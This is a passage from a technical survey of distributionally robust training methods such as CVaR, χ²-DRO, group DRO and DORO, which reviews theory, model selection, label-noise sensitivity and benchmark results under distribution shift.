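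Their portfolio experiment minimised CVaR at $\alpha = 10^{-5}$ over ten assets, with batches of 256 and 500 steps. The safe start set the threshold to 6.67, twice the appropriate value for the initial portfolio. The unsafe start set it to the average loss, −0.085. Importance sampling draws extreme losses more often and corrects for the oversampling. With it, the safe start came within 5% of the optimum in all 100 runs at a step size of 0.1 and in 98 runs at a step size of 1, but in none at the other four step sizes, which ranged from 0.001 to 100. No run with an unsafe start or without importance sampling came within 5%.

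Ordinary sampling was unlikely to work here because only about one of the 128,000 outcomes drawn in a run would fall in the worst $10^{-5}$. Importance sampling helped because the experiment could simulate new returns from a known distribution. With a fixed dataset, a method can draw the rare examples more often but cannot generate new ones. At the values of $\alpha$ common in machine learning, updates to the threshold are also much less lopsided, and mini-batch CVaR avoids these updates by computing a new threshold for every batch.

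Lam and Meesena also trained a small neural network to classify telescope images. The objective heavily penalised correct predictions that changed when random noise was added to the input, so it dealt with noisy inputs rather than reweighted examples. The unsafe start was an ordinarily trained network with 84.5% accuracy, and 64.6% of its correct predictions stayed the same under noise. For the safe start, they raised one bias in the last layer until the network predicted the same class for almost every image. This lowered accuracy to 66.5% but raised the share of correct predictions that stayed the same to 99.2%.

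The goal was more than 80% accuracy with at least 99% survival. SGD reached it at two of seven step sizes from the safe start and at none from the unsafe start. Adam reached it at three step sizes from the safe start and two from the unsafe start, probably because it rescales very large gradients. The gap between SGD's two starts is smaller than these counts imply, because its best run from the unsafe start had 79.5% accuracy and 98.6% survival. With large steps from the unsafe start, SGD predicted the larger class for every image, which gave 64.0% accuracy and 100% survival, so selecting on a tail-risk term alone would have chosen a useless classifier.

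### Selecting a model without data from the new distribution

Validation data can determine the robustness level only if they resemble the future data in the relevant way. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reliable learning from the training sample alone is generally impossible under arbitrary unknown shifts. The selection criterion must therefore include an assumption about the shift.

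Suppose training at three values of $\alpha$ gives the following error rates in the health-risk example. The rates are hypothetical.

| Training | Majority | Minority | Average, 10% minority | Average, 30% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, $\alpha = 1$ | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 15.5% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 1/3$ | 7% | 25% | 8.8% | 12.4% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 15% | 20% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

Choosing the model with the highest average accuracy on a validation set with the old mixture leads to ERM. This method needs no group labels, but it relies on future patients resembling past ones, so it tends to undo the purpose of robust training. Choosing by worst-group accuracy leads to $\alpha = 0.1$. This requires group labels in the validation data and ignores accuracy on every group except the worst-off. The model trained at $\alpha = 1/3$ is best for the new mixture, but finding it requires both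 group labels and a forecast of the new proportions.

Group labels may be affordable for a small validation set even when they are too expensive for the whole training set. The method in *Just Train Twice* trains without group labels but uses them in validation to choose its settings. Such results do not show how well a method would perform with no group labels at all.

CVaR on the validation losses, with the same $\alpha$ for every candidate, is a selection criterion that needs no group labels. If the loss only counts errors, the CVaR is $\min(1, e/\alpha)$ for an overall error rate $e$, so it can only rank models by average accuracy or leave them tied. With logarithmic loss the ranking can differ, because confident mistakes count for more, but the examples with the highest loss need not belong to any disadvantaged group. Class labels can also stand in for group labels, as they did when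 Mehta and colleagues measured test errors on product reviews and wildlife photographs. Using class labels this way on validation data would detect a class that the model handles badly but would miss a group spread across several classes.

Selecting settings by worst-group accuracy is also noisy. If a validation set of 1,000 patients includes 100 from the minority, a minority error rate of 25% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the difference between 25% and 20% in the table could easily be due to chance. Searching over many settings makes this worse. The best validation score is partly due to luck, so the selected model's worst-group accuracy will usually be lower on new data.

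## When robust training leaves the classifier unchanged or follows bad data

Even an optimiser that finds the exact minimum of a robust objective can produce a disappointing model. Robust training may end at the same classifier as ERM, or give most of the weight to mislabelled examples. The test distribution may also lie outside the uncertainty set.

### Robust error rates rank classifiers as ERM does

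*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) starts with the loss that matters most in classification, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model errs on a share $e$ of the training distribution, and the second player can choose any weights within a given f-divergence of uniform.

All errors have the same loss, so the second player gains nothing by treating them differently. Averaging the weights over all the errors, and separately over all the correct predictions, leaves the weighted loss unchanged. It cannot increase the divergence either, because $f$ is convex. The worst case therefore depends on the model only through $e$. For a χ² constraint it is

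$$\min\Big\{1,\; e + \sqrt{2\rho\, e(1-e)}\Big\},$$

which rises with $e$ until it reaches 1. Hu and colleagues prove the same for f-divergences in general. As with CVaR in the previous section, ranking models by robust error is therefore the same as ranking them by average error, except that models whose robust error is 1 are tied.

### What carries over to training losses

Error counts are hard to minimise directly, so practitioners train classifiers on smoother losses such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove two weaker results for these losses.

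If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, robust training has a solution that predicts the most common label at every input, just as ERM does. If the robust classifier instead predicted the rarer label at some input, the worst-case weights would have to favour that label there, because the classifier is the best response to those weights. But examples with the common label have the higher loss under this prediction. Moving weight back to them would raise the weighted loss and bring the weights closer to uniform, so the original weights could not have been the worst case.

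In a simple example, CVaR also makes the model less confident without making it prefer the other label. At some input, 80% of the labels are positive, and ERM with logarithmic loss predicts a probability of 80%. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ can at most double the weight of the negative labels, to 40%, so the prediction falls to 60%. At $\alpha = 0.4$ it falls to 50%. A smaller $\alpha$ does not lower it further, because below 50% the positive labels would have the higher loss and the weight would move to them.

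The second result covers any model with a single output, including neural networks. Worst-case weights rise with the loss, so every stationary point of the robust objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. For example, the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, where the margin $z$ is positive when the prediction is correct. Its exponential is $1 + e^{-z}$, so with the KL penalty at $\nu = 1$, minimising the robust objective is equivalent to minimising the average of $e^{-z}$, the exponential loss used in boosting. Minimising either loss favours the most common label, but outliers affect the exponential loss far more. At $z = -5$ it is about 148, while the logistic loss is about 5.

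The two classifiers can still differ in practice, because a linear model that cannot fit all the data has to trade some errors against others, and a steeper loss changes that trade-off. CVaR also bounds the logarithmic loss of every large enough subgroup, but a smaller upper bound on that loss need not mean fewer errors. In regression, where training and testing usually use the same loss, Hu and colleagues accept that the robustness is real, though they warn that it makes the model very sensitive to outliers.

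### One weight per group

Their remedy is to give the second player less freedom. The user divides the data into groups, by class, time or place for example, and the second player can change only the proportions of the groups. With a χ² constraint that is not too large, the robust error rate becomes

$$e + \sqrt{2\rho}\;\times\;\text{standard deviation of the error rate across groups},$$

where larger groups count for more in the standard deviation. Two models with the same average error can now have different robust errors.

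The table shows both kinds of set applied to the three hypothetical health-risk models from the previous section. The radius is $\rho = 2/9$, the divergence calculated there for the expected change in population.

| Model | Average error | Robust error, one weight per example | Robust error, one weight per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8.5% | 27.1% | 15.5% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 1/3$ | 8.8% | 27.7% | 12.4% |
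| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 15.5% | 39.6% | 16.5% |

ERM looks best when each example has its own weight, but when all examples in a group share one weight, the robust error equals the error rate in the new population and the second model is best.

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a KL radius of 0.5 and 50 random splits of each dataset. They measured the average error, and the worst-case error when the class proportions could change. On the adult dataset, ERM had an average error of 15.3% and a worst-case error of 30.4%. Robust training with one weight per example hardly changed either figure. With one weight per class, the average error rose to 18.7%, but the worst-case error fell to 19.1%.

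The structured method had the lowest worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets and tied with ERM on the other. The test favours it because the evaluation used the same groups, divergence and radius as its training. Training with one weight per example never gave a lower average error than ERM, and on most datasets its worst-case error was no lower either.

### Networks that fit every training example

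Weights are meant to influence how a classifier trades errors on some training examples against errors on others. Large neural networks can avoid this trade-off because they can classify every training example correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with fixed class weights by training a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other.

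Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship between the two. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Models with the same weighting but different random starting parameters agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some random variation, but the weights clearly made little difference.

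The logistic loss explains much of this. Once a model separates the classes, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing the scale $a$ of its outputs. An example with margin $z$ then has a loss close to $e^{-az}$, and multiplying that loss by 256 is equivalent to reducing the margin by $(\log 256)/a$, which is 0.55 at $a = 10$ and 0.0055 at $a = 1{,}000$. For a linear model, the boundary approaches the one farthest from its nearest examples, however the examples are weighted. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how the effect of the weights fades.

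The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to detect paraphrases, its predictions under extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, while practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the weights still matter after a finite number of steps, through the margin and the balance between the training and target distributions.

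A ridge penalty restored part of the weights' effect by keeping the outputs small. Byrd and Lipton object that this leaves users adjusting the penalty to get the weighting they want, with no principle for choosing its size. Dropout did not restore the effect. A residual network with batch normalisation still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, but the response disappeared without the normalisation. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions, but weighting the loss to compensate for the imbalance did not.

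### A theory for changing weights

Robust training changes the weights on the training losses as it runs, so results for fixed weights do not necessarily apply to it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyses every method that takes gradient steps on a weighted average of the training losses, whether or not the weights change.

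Their simplest theorem concerns a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. The gradient of each example's loss is a multiple of that example's input vector, so every step adds some combination of the input vectors to the starting point. If these vectors are linearly independent, only one point reachable in this way fits all the data. Training that drives the loss to zero must end there, however the weights on the examples change. Suppose the only training example has input $(1, 1)$ and target 2. The parameters $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ all fit it, but training that starts at zero moves only along the diagonal and ends at $(1, 1)$, and the example's weight affects only how fast it gets there.

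Zhai and colleagues confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Adding a ridge penalty of 0.1 made no difference. With a penalty of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods reached different solutions.

They extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. With a ridge penalty, the robust network's predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most an amount on the order of the square root of the remaining training loss. The example weights can therefore matter much only if the penalty noticeably worsens the fit. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, they show that the decision boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary if every example's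 weight stays above some positive level.

That last condition excludes plain CVaR, which gives many examples zero weight, although focusing on the highest losses also tends to increase the smallest margin. The theorems also assume very long training, and real networks are neither infinitely wide nor nearly linear. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge these limits but reply that early stopping, while helpful on some easy tasks, has not produced significant gains over ERM in real applications.

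The theory suggests several ways to avoid this problem. Training can start from a better point, such as a pretrained model, use more data, require larger margins for small groups, or replace the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly as the margin grows. If the loss at a large margin $z$ is $1/z$, weighting it by 256 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, however large the margin is, so the weight never loses its effect.

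### Group DRO with strong regularisation

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested whether preventing a perfect fit makes robust training useful. They fine-tuned standard pretrained networks on three tasks where an irrelevant feature predicts the label for most examples but not all:

- Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
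- CelebA asks for the hair colour of celebrities. Blond men supply 1,387 of 162,770 images.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and 1,521 of 206,175 pairs contain such a word although the second sentence follows from the first.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group of the test set. The strong penalties were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual ridge coefficient.

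| Task and regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong ridge penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong ridge penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

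Under standard regularisation, group DRO and ERM both fitted at least 99% of the worst group's training examples. Group DRO had no advantage on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it does not help in this regime, but on Waterbirds it was 17 percentage points better than ERM, even though both models fitted every training image. Two methods can therefore fit all the data in a realistic training run and still produce different classifiers.

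Group DRO improved greatly with strong regularisation or early stopping, but ERM got worse on both image tasks, because a model trained with ERM makes its unavoidable errors on the smallest groups. The gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM (21.3%) and group DRO (84.6%) therefore exaggerates the benefit of robustness, since nobody who cared about worst-group accuracy would choose that ERM model.

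A fairer comparison tuned each method for worst-group accuracy on validation data and included fixed weighting, which samples every group equally often. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for fixed weighting and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Most of the gain on images therefore came from balancing the groups rather than from adapting the weights. On MultiNLI, however, fixed weighting reached only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Group DRO's average accuracy was between 1.4 and 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

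With regularisation, accuracy also falls more from training to test in some groups than in others. On Waterbirds the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group with $n_g$ examples, so that training gives small groups more weight. With a strong ridge penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

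Fixed weights can do so well partly because robust training always corresponds to some fixed weighting. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove that every local minimum of the group objective is a stationary point of some fixed weighted average of the group losses. If the losses are convex, this point also minimises the average, so ERM on data rebalanced with those weights would have sufficed, had the weights been known in advance. If the losses are non-convex, the point may not be a minimum of the average. In the earlier example with losses $2 + w - w^2$ and $2 - w - w^2$, the point $w = 0$ is a local minimum of the larger loss but a maximum of their equal-weight average.

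### Wrong labels get large weights

Suppose five examples have losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the last one has the wrong label. ERM gives it a fifth of the weight, and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.4$ gives it half. More generally, if a share $c$ of the labels is wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they get a share $\min(1, c/\alpha)$ of the CVaR weight. With 5% wrong labels, they get half the weight at $\alpha = 0.1$ and all of it at $\alpha = 0.05$.

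Strong regularisation does not remove this difficulty and may make it worse. A network that memorises every label ends up with low losses on the mislabelled examples too. If a penalty stops it from memorising the wrong labels, the losses on those examples stay high, and so do the weights that robust training gives them.

In their 2021 DORO paper, Zhai and colleagues found that robust training performed poorly and unstably on large real datasets, and that outliers were a direct cause. They tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, by removing suspected outliers and by flipping 20% of the labels.

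DORO assumes that the training data mix a clean distribution with a share $c$ of arbitrary examples. Kuhn and colleagues trace this model to Huber's work in the 1960s. DORO first drops the share $c$ of examples with the highest losses, then computes the worst-case weights for the rest. With $c = 0.2$, it drops the loss of 10 in the list above. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.4$ on the other four then gives weights of 0.625 and 0.375 to the losses of 4 and 3, and CVaR falls from 7 to about 3.6. Zhai and colleagues report that DORO improved the performance and stability of CVaR and χ² training on large datasets.

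But if the fifth example has a correct label and belongs to a rare group, DORO gives it no weight, which is less than ERM gives it. Rare examples and mislabelled ones can both have a high loss, so the loss alone isn't enough to tell them apart. If a group makes up 1% of the data and DORO drops 2%, it can drop the whole group. Other information, such as rechecked labels or a validation set with group labels, is therefore needed to choose the share to drop. Zhai and colleagues also needed group labels to select their models.

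*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's filtering algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean. This can happen with high-dimensional data. Suppose 95% of the points have 10,000 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, so nearly all of them lie about 100 units from the centre. The other 5% are outliers at a single point 90 units away. Dropping the 5% of points with the highest squared error removes only genuine data, and the outliers shift the estimated mean by about 4.7 units. A method that compared the variance in different directions would easily find the outliers.

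The same work argues that DORO's theoretical guarantees are weak. Loss grows with the square of the distance from the minimum, so a bound of order $\sqrt c$ on the error in the loss gives only a bound of order $c^{1/4}$ on the error in the parameters. At $c = 0.01$, ignoring constants, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.32. Standard methods in robust statistics often give stronger guarantees.

Some extreme values are genuine, and removing them would bias the result. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, consider revenues that are usually small but occasionally huge, and seek an estimate of the mean that rarely exceeds the true value. They prove that a worst case over a KL set gives the least conservative estimate with the required reliability, whereas a variance penalty overcompensates for outliers. For example, 99 revenues of 1 and one of 1,000 have a mean of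 10.99. At a radius of $\rho = 0.01$, subtracting $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}}$ gives −3.1, but a worst case over distributions of non-negative revenues cannot fall below zero.

This result supports using KL sets when the outliers are unusually large gains. It does not cover mislabelled examples, which produce unusually large losses, because Van Parys and Zwart assume that losses have an upper limit.

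### Shifts that weights cannot imitate

Even with clean data, an uncertainty set contains only reweightings of the observed input-label pairs. For a retailer predicting which customers will leave, the table shows how its customers might change and whether reweighting the training data can reproduce each change while keeping the share of each kind of customer the same.

| Customers | Training data | Share leaving later | Weights that imitate the change |
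|---|---|---|---|
| Large discount | 70 left, 30 stayed | 30% | multiply leavers by 0.43 and stayers by 2.33 |
| No discount | 0 left, 100 stayed | 20% | none |
| New loyalty scheme | no customers | any | none |

The first change alters the relation between input and label, but reweighting the training data can reproduce it because both outcomes occur there. CVaR allows the necessary weights if $\alpha$ is at most 3/7, or about 0.43. Reweighting cannot reproduce the second change, which requires customers who left without a discount, or the third, which requires inputs that the retailer has never observed. Missing outcomes, as in the second change, are common in detailed data. If every input occurs only once, reweighting can reduce the influence of its label but cannot replace that label with another.

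The classifier can still perform poorly under a shift inside the set. For the discount customers alone, ERM predicts a 70% chance of leaving. CVaR at $\alpha = 3/7$ lowers this to 50%, for the reason given earlier, and reduces the logarithmic loss after the change from 0.95 to 0.69. But a 50% prediction still favours neither outcome, whereas always predicting that these customers will stay would be wrong for only 30% of them.

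Changes of this kind often come from variables missing from the data. Suppose the retailer has two types of discount customer, who leave at different rates, but does not record the type. If one type becomes more common, the share who leave changes even among customers with the same recorded data. Weights on individual examples can represent this change, since each example comes from a customer of one type or the other, but only if both types appear in the training data.

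Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, argue that such changes are common in tabular data and that dealing with them requires some labelled examples from the new population. They studied 7,650 pairs of training and test populations, built from American states and three prediction tasks. A language model converted each record into numerical features, and a small neural network made the prediction. On the task of predicting public health insurance, fine-tuning the network on 32 labelled examples from the new state improved performance by 1.2 percentage points on average and by 5.4 points on the 500 hardest pairs. The version without fine-tuning also used 32 labelled examples from the new state, to choose its settings. With 64 labelled examples, fine-tuning on half of them worked better on two of the three tasks than using all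 of them to choose settings.

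## Test results under distribution shift

Robust training lowers the worst-case loss over reweightings of the training data. Whether it also helps on new data depends on how they differ from the training data. Results vary most between methods that reweight single examples and those that reweight whole groups.

### What a fair test needs

The most informative test data come from a different source, such as another hospital, state or year. In a random split of one dataset, both parts contain the same mixture of groups, so average accuracy does not show how a model would cope with another mixture. Accuracy on each group does show this, provided that the groups themselves do not change. Kim and colleagues derive the exact effect of a new mixture on a fixed model. If group $k$ has average loss $R_k$ and its share changes from $\pi_k$ to $\pi'_k$, then

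$$R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{train}} = A \cdot s \cdot \big(\max_k R_k - \min_k R_k\big), \qquad s = \frac12 \sum_k |\pi'_k - \pi_k|, \qquad -1 \le A \le 1.$$

The growing groups gain a total share $s$, which the shrinking groups lose. The average loss changes by $s$ times the difference between the losses of the growing and shrinking groups, and this difference is at most the gap between the worst and best groups. In the health-risk example, the minority's share rises from 10% to 30%, so $s = 0.2$. The two groups' error rates differ by 35 points, so the overall error rate rises by 7 points.

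The training mixture affects the gap too. Suppose ERM minimises $p R_1 + (1-p) R_2$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the risks on two groups. Then $R_2 - R_1$ never decreases as the first group's share $p$ of the training data grows. This follows from comparing the solutions at a lower and a higher $p$. Each is at least as good as the other on its own mixture, and adding these two inequalities gives the result.

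A test should report accuracy on the new data as well as the drop from the old data. A model that falls from 90% to 80% has a larger drop than one that falls from 82% to 80%, but the two are equally accurate on the new data. A test should also report average accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy, because a method can equalise groups by making most of them worse.

The baselines also need equal tuning. On the Ecom Offers data, for example, almost all of ALSO's apparent gain over a separately tuned AdamW came from its settings. Worst-group accuracy is often measured on few examples and can vary widely between runs, so comparisons need more than one random seed.

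### Robust training and ERM on digits and ImageNet

Levy and colleagues compared CVaR and the two χ² objectives with ERM on test data, using linear classifiers on frozen features. Typed digits made up 1% of their Digits training set but 44% of the test set, which combined 10,000 handwritten images with 8,000 typed ones. Reweighting can represent this large subpopulation shift. The network that produced the features was trained only on handwritten digits. They treated each combination of digit and source as a subgroup, and the hardest was usually the typed 9.

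For ImageNet, the training and test images had the same mixture of classes. Levy and colleagues measured robustness by performance on the ten worst of the 1,000 classes. They ran the mini-batch versions of robust training with five seeds. They chose ERM's ridge penalty separately for the best worst-subgroup loss and the best worst-subgroup accuracy, so ERM also benefited from group information, although the robust methods had an extra setting to tune.

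| Change from ERM to robust training | Digits | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss, worst subgroup or ten worst classes | 17.5% to 27% lower | 5.6% to 9% lower |
| Accuracy, worst subgroup or ten worst classes | slightly higher | about 4 points higher |
| Average logarithmic loss | slightly higher | up to 10% higher |
| Average accuracy | no visible change | about 1 point lower |

The Digits results are the stronger evidence for robust training. The worst subgroup's loss fell considerably, while the average loss rose only slightly. Training needed no group labels, but choosing the robustness level required a validation set with subgroup labels.

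On ImageNet, the loss in overall accuracy affected far more images than the gain on the hardest classes. The test set has 50 images per class, so a gain of 4 points on ten classes means about 20 more correct predictions, while a loss of 1 point across all 50,000 images means about 500 more errors. This trade-off makes sense only if mistakes on the hardest classes matter far more than others.

On the hard cases, robust training improved loss more than accuracy, at least on Digits, where accuracy was already high. Levy and colleagues point out that logarithmic loss measures how well a model's predicted probabilities match the outcomes, which matters when people act on those probabilities. They expect robust training to be most useful when the data contain distinct subgroups and good probability estimates are important, but they expect methods that directly target the evaluated groups to do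 better.

These gains did not require minimising the objective to high accuracy. On Digits, CVaR training reached its best test performance in fewer than 50 epochs, but took at least 115 to come within 2% of the best training objective. Too much bias did affect test performance. Digits models trained with batches of 10 behaved more like ERM models on the test set, as the theory predicts for small batches.

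### What Prospect's better optimisation bought

Mehta and colleagues tested Prospect on two datasets from WILDS, Koh and colleagues' benchmark of real distribution shifts. In Amazon Reviews, a model predicts a rating of one to five stars from the text of a review, and the test reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews. In iWildCam, a model identifies animals in photographs from cameras in the wild, and the locations, angles and lighting change.

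The experiments used linear classifiers trained on 10,000 reviews and 20,000 photographs. The features for the reviews came from BERT, a language model first fine-tuned on separate Amazon reviews. Those for the photographs came from an image network trained on ImageNet. The evaluation grouped examples by their true labels, so the scores show which ratings and species were difficult, but not which reviewers or cameras were.

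On Amazon Reviews, the worst group's error under the 2-extremile averaged 77.38% for Prospect and 77.53% for Saddle-SAGA over the last ten passes, a negligible difference. Both models did badly, since choosing a rating at random would give an error of 80% in every group. Prospect's clearer advantage was stability. Its error did not change measurably over those ten passes, whereas Saddle-SAGA's had a standard deviation of 1.57 points, so the quality of a Saddle-SAGA model depended on when training stopped. These standard deviations measure variation between passes, not between seeds.

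On iWildCam, minimising the training objective better did not always lead to lower test error. Prospect and Saddle-SAGA both minimised the objective better than LSVRG did, but LSVRG and Prospect had a median group error almost one point lower than Saddle-SAGA's. Mehta and colleagues used the median here because the dataset has many classes, so this score does not measure performance on the worst classes.

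They also measured fairness with the statistical parity score, the largest difference between a model's predictions for groups with different values of a protected attribute. A score of zero means the distribution of predictions is the same for every group. The models did not receive the protected attribute as an input.

- When predicting hospital readmission for diabetes patients, with gender as the attribute, Prospect's score under CVaR averaged 0.82% over the last ten passes. LSVRG's averaged 1.38% and continued to fluctuate.
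- When predicting income, with race as the attribute, Saddle-SAGA's score did not improve during training. SGD got a better score than Prospect, although it had removed only about 90% of the initial gap to the optimum on the CVaR objective.

Statistical parity does not depend on whether the predictions are right, which makes the SGD result less surprising. For example, a model that predicts the same income for everyone has perfect parity. CVaR bounds the average loss of every large enough group, but two groups can have equal losses and very different predictions. Parity may still be the right goal for some decisions, but it has to be measured separately because a low CVaR does not guarantee it.

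In these experiments, better optimisation made the end point reproducible and changed results on test data by about a percentage point or less. The experiments do not show how much the robust objective itself helped, because every method in the main comparison minimised a robust objective rather than the plain average.

### Benchmarks with new populations

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) independently compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in which the test data come from a different population than the training data. For five of the tasks, the table shows the loss of accuracy for the best tuned model of two standard kinds, XGBoost and LightGBM, which both combine many decision trees.

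| Prediction | What differs in the test data | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | school | 34.5 points |
| Borrower repays a home equity loan | estimated risk level | 22.6 points |
| Diabetes patient returns to hospital within 30 days | source of admission | 5.9 points |
| Person has diabetes | race | 4.5 points |
| Worker earns at least \$56,000 | region | 1.3 points |

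The robust methods were CVaR and χ² training with one weight per example, and group DRO with one weight per domain, such as a school or region. All used an ordinary neural network. Gardner and colleagues ran 100 tuning trials for each method and chose the settings with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training population.

No method consistently beat any of the three tree models, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The robust methods tended to lose less accuracy between the two populations, but only because they were less accurate on the training population, and they were no more accurate on the new one. This held for both kinds of reweighting, although group DRO could run on only ten of the 15 tasks because the other five have a single training domain.

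Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which the tuned tree models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, which should favour any method that copes better with shift. But they selected settings by accuracy on the old population, which pushes every method towards ERM and so counts against the robust methods. Comparing robust networks with trees also does not separate the effect of the objective from that of the model. An exploratory test of robust objectives with more specialised networks did not change the overall results.

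The kind of shift partly explains the result. Group DRO minimises loss on the worst-performing training school, but the test schools are new and may differ from all the training schools. Changes in label frequencies also had a large effect. Together with accuracy on the training population, they explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new population across tasks and models. Group DRO with one group per label targets these changes directly, but it and another method for label shift often lowered accuracy on both populations.

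Zeng and colleagues used a more generous selection rule in their study of American states, tuning every method's settings on labelled examples from the new state. They tested 22 algorithms, including five robust ones that use a weight per example or a related uncertainty set: CVaR, χ², KL, Wasserstein and a method that combines several kinds of set. Each training and test set had 20,000 people.

This comparison covers only cases where one algorithm beat all the others by more than one point of F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. An ordinary neural network using features from a language model came first in 85% of these cases for predicting income, 78% for predicting whether a person had moved house and 45% for predicting public health insurance. Methods using the original columns, including robust methods and trees, came first in the remaining cases.

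Among the 500 state pairs where the relation between inputs and labels changed most, switching an ordinary network to the language-model features raised F1 by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 points for moving house, but lowered it for health insurance. The benefit of better features can therefore vary by task, as can that of a robust objective, though the gains here required no change to the objective.

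Zeng and colleagues also cite WhyShift, an earlier benchmark with 169 pairs of populations, as evidence that robust optimisation is ineffective on real tabular shifts. A possible reason is that, in their own analysis, most of the accuracy lost between states came from changes in the label for a given input, which reweighting can only partly reproduce.

### One weight per example on five datasets

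In a more recent comparison, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested robust methods on an easier kind of shift. They used five datasets whose training and test examples come from the same source. The tasks were to predict whether a person has a high income (Adult), whether a bank's customer opens a deposit after a marketing call (Bank), whether a credit-card holder defaults (Default), whether a visit to an online shop ends in a purchase (Shoppers) and whether a taxi ride lasts over half an hour (Taxi).

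For each dataset, they took several two-valued attributes, such as sex or whether it was a weekend, and paired each attribute with the true label to form four groups. Mean group accuracy is the accuracy the model would have if the four groups were equally common, and worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The table shows both scores averaged over the attributes, then over the five datasets and three seeds.

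| Method | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, ordinary network | 72.14% | 44.67% |
| CVaR | 69.10% | 45.62% |
| χ² | 70.00% | 47.82% |
| KL | 69.03% | 43.22% |
| XGBoost | 72.88% | 46.03% |
| TabPFN-3, pretrained | 73.75% | 47.94% |

On these averages, the three robust objectives lowered mean group accuracy by 2 to 3 points. CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 1.0 point and χ² raised it by 3.2, while KL lowered it by 1.5. The pretrained TabPFN-3, which had no robust training, matched the χ² model's worst-group accuracy and had higher mean group accuracy.

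The comparison is imperfect because Kim and colleagues trained the ERM network themselves but copied the robust results from earlier work by Tong and colleagues. The Taxi results suggest that the two sets of runs may also have differed in other ways. The ERM network's mean group accuracy there was 75.3%, while all eight methods with copied results scored between 62.3% and 69.5%, including one that does not reweight the data. Without Taxi, the loss in mean group accuracy shrinks to between 0.7 and 1.4 points, and the worst-group gains become 1.9 points for CVaR, 2.7 for χ² and 0.6 for KL.

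Results also vary widely across seeds. On Taxi, the KL model's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 23.7 points. If the seeds are independent, the standard errors of the average differences from ERM are about 1.1 points for CVaR, 0.9 for χ² and 2.9 for KL. Only the χ² gain clearly exceeds this noise, and even the χ² model was 2 points worse than ERM on Bank.

Variation across seeds does not capture the uncertainty from small test groups. Shoppers has 1,233 test sessions, and about 85% end without a purchase, so fewer than 200 purchases are split between two groups. In a group of 50 sessions, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

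### Weights for estimated and known groups

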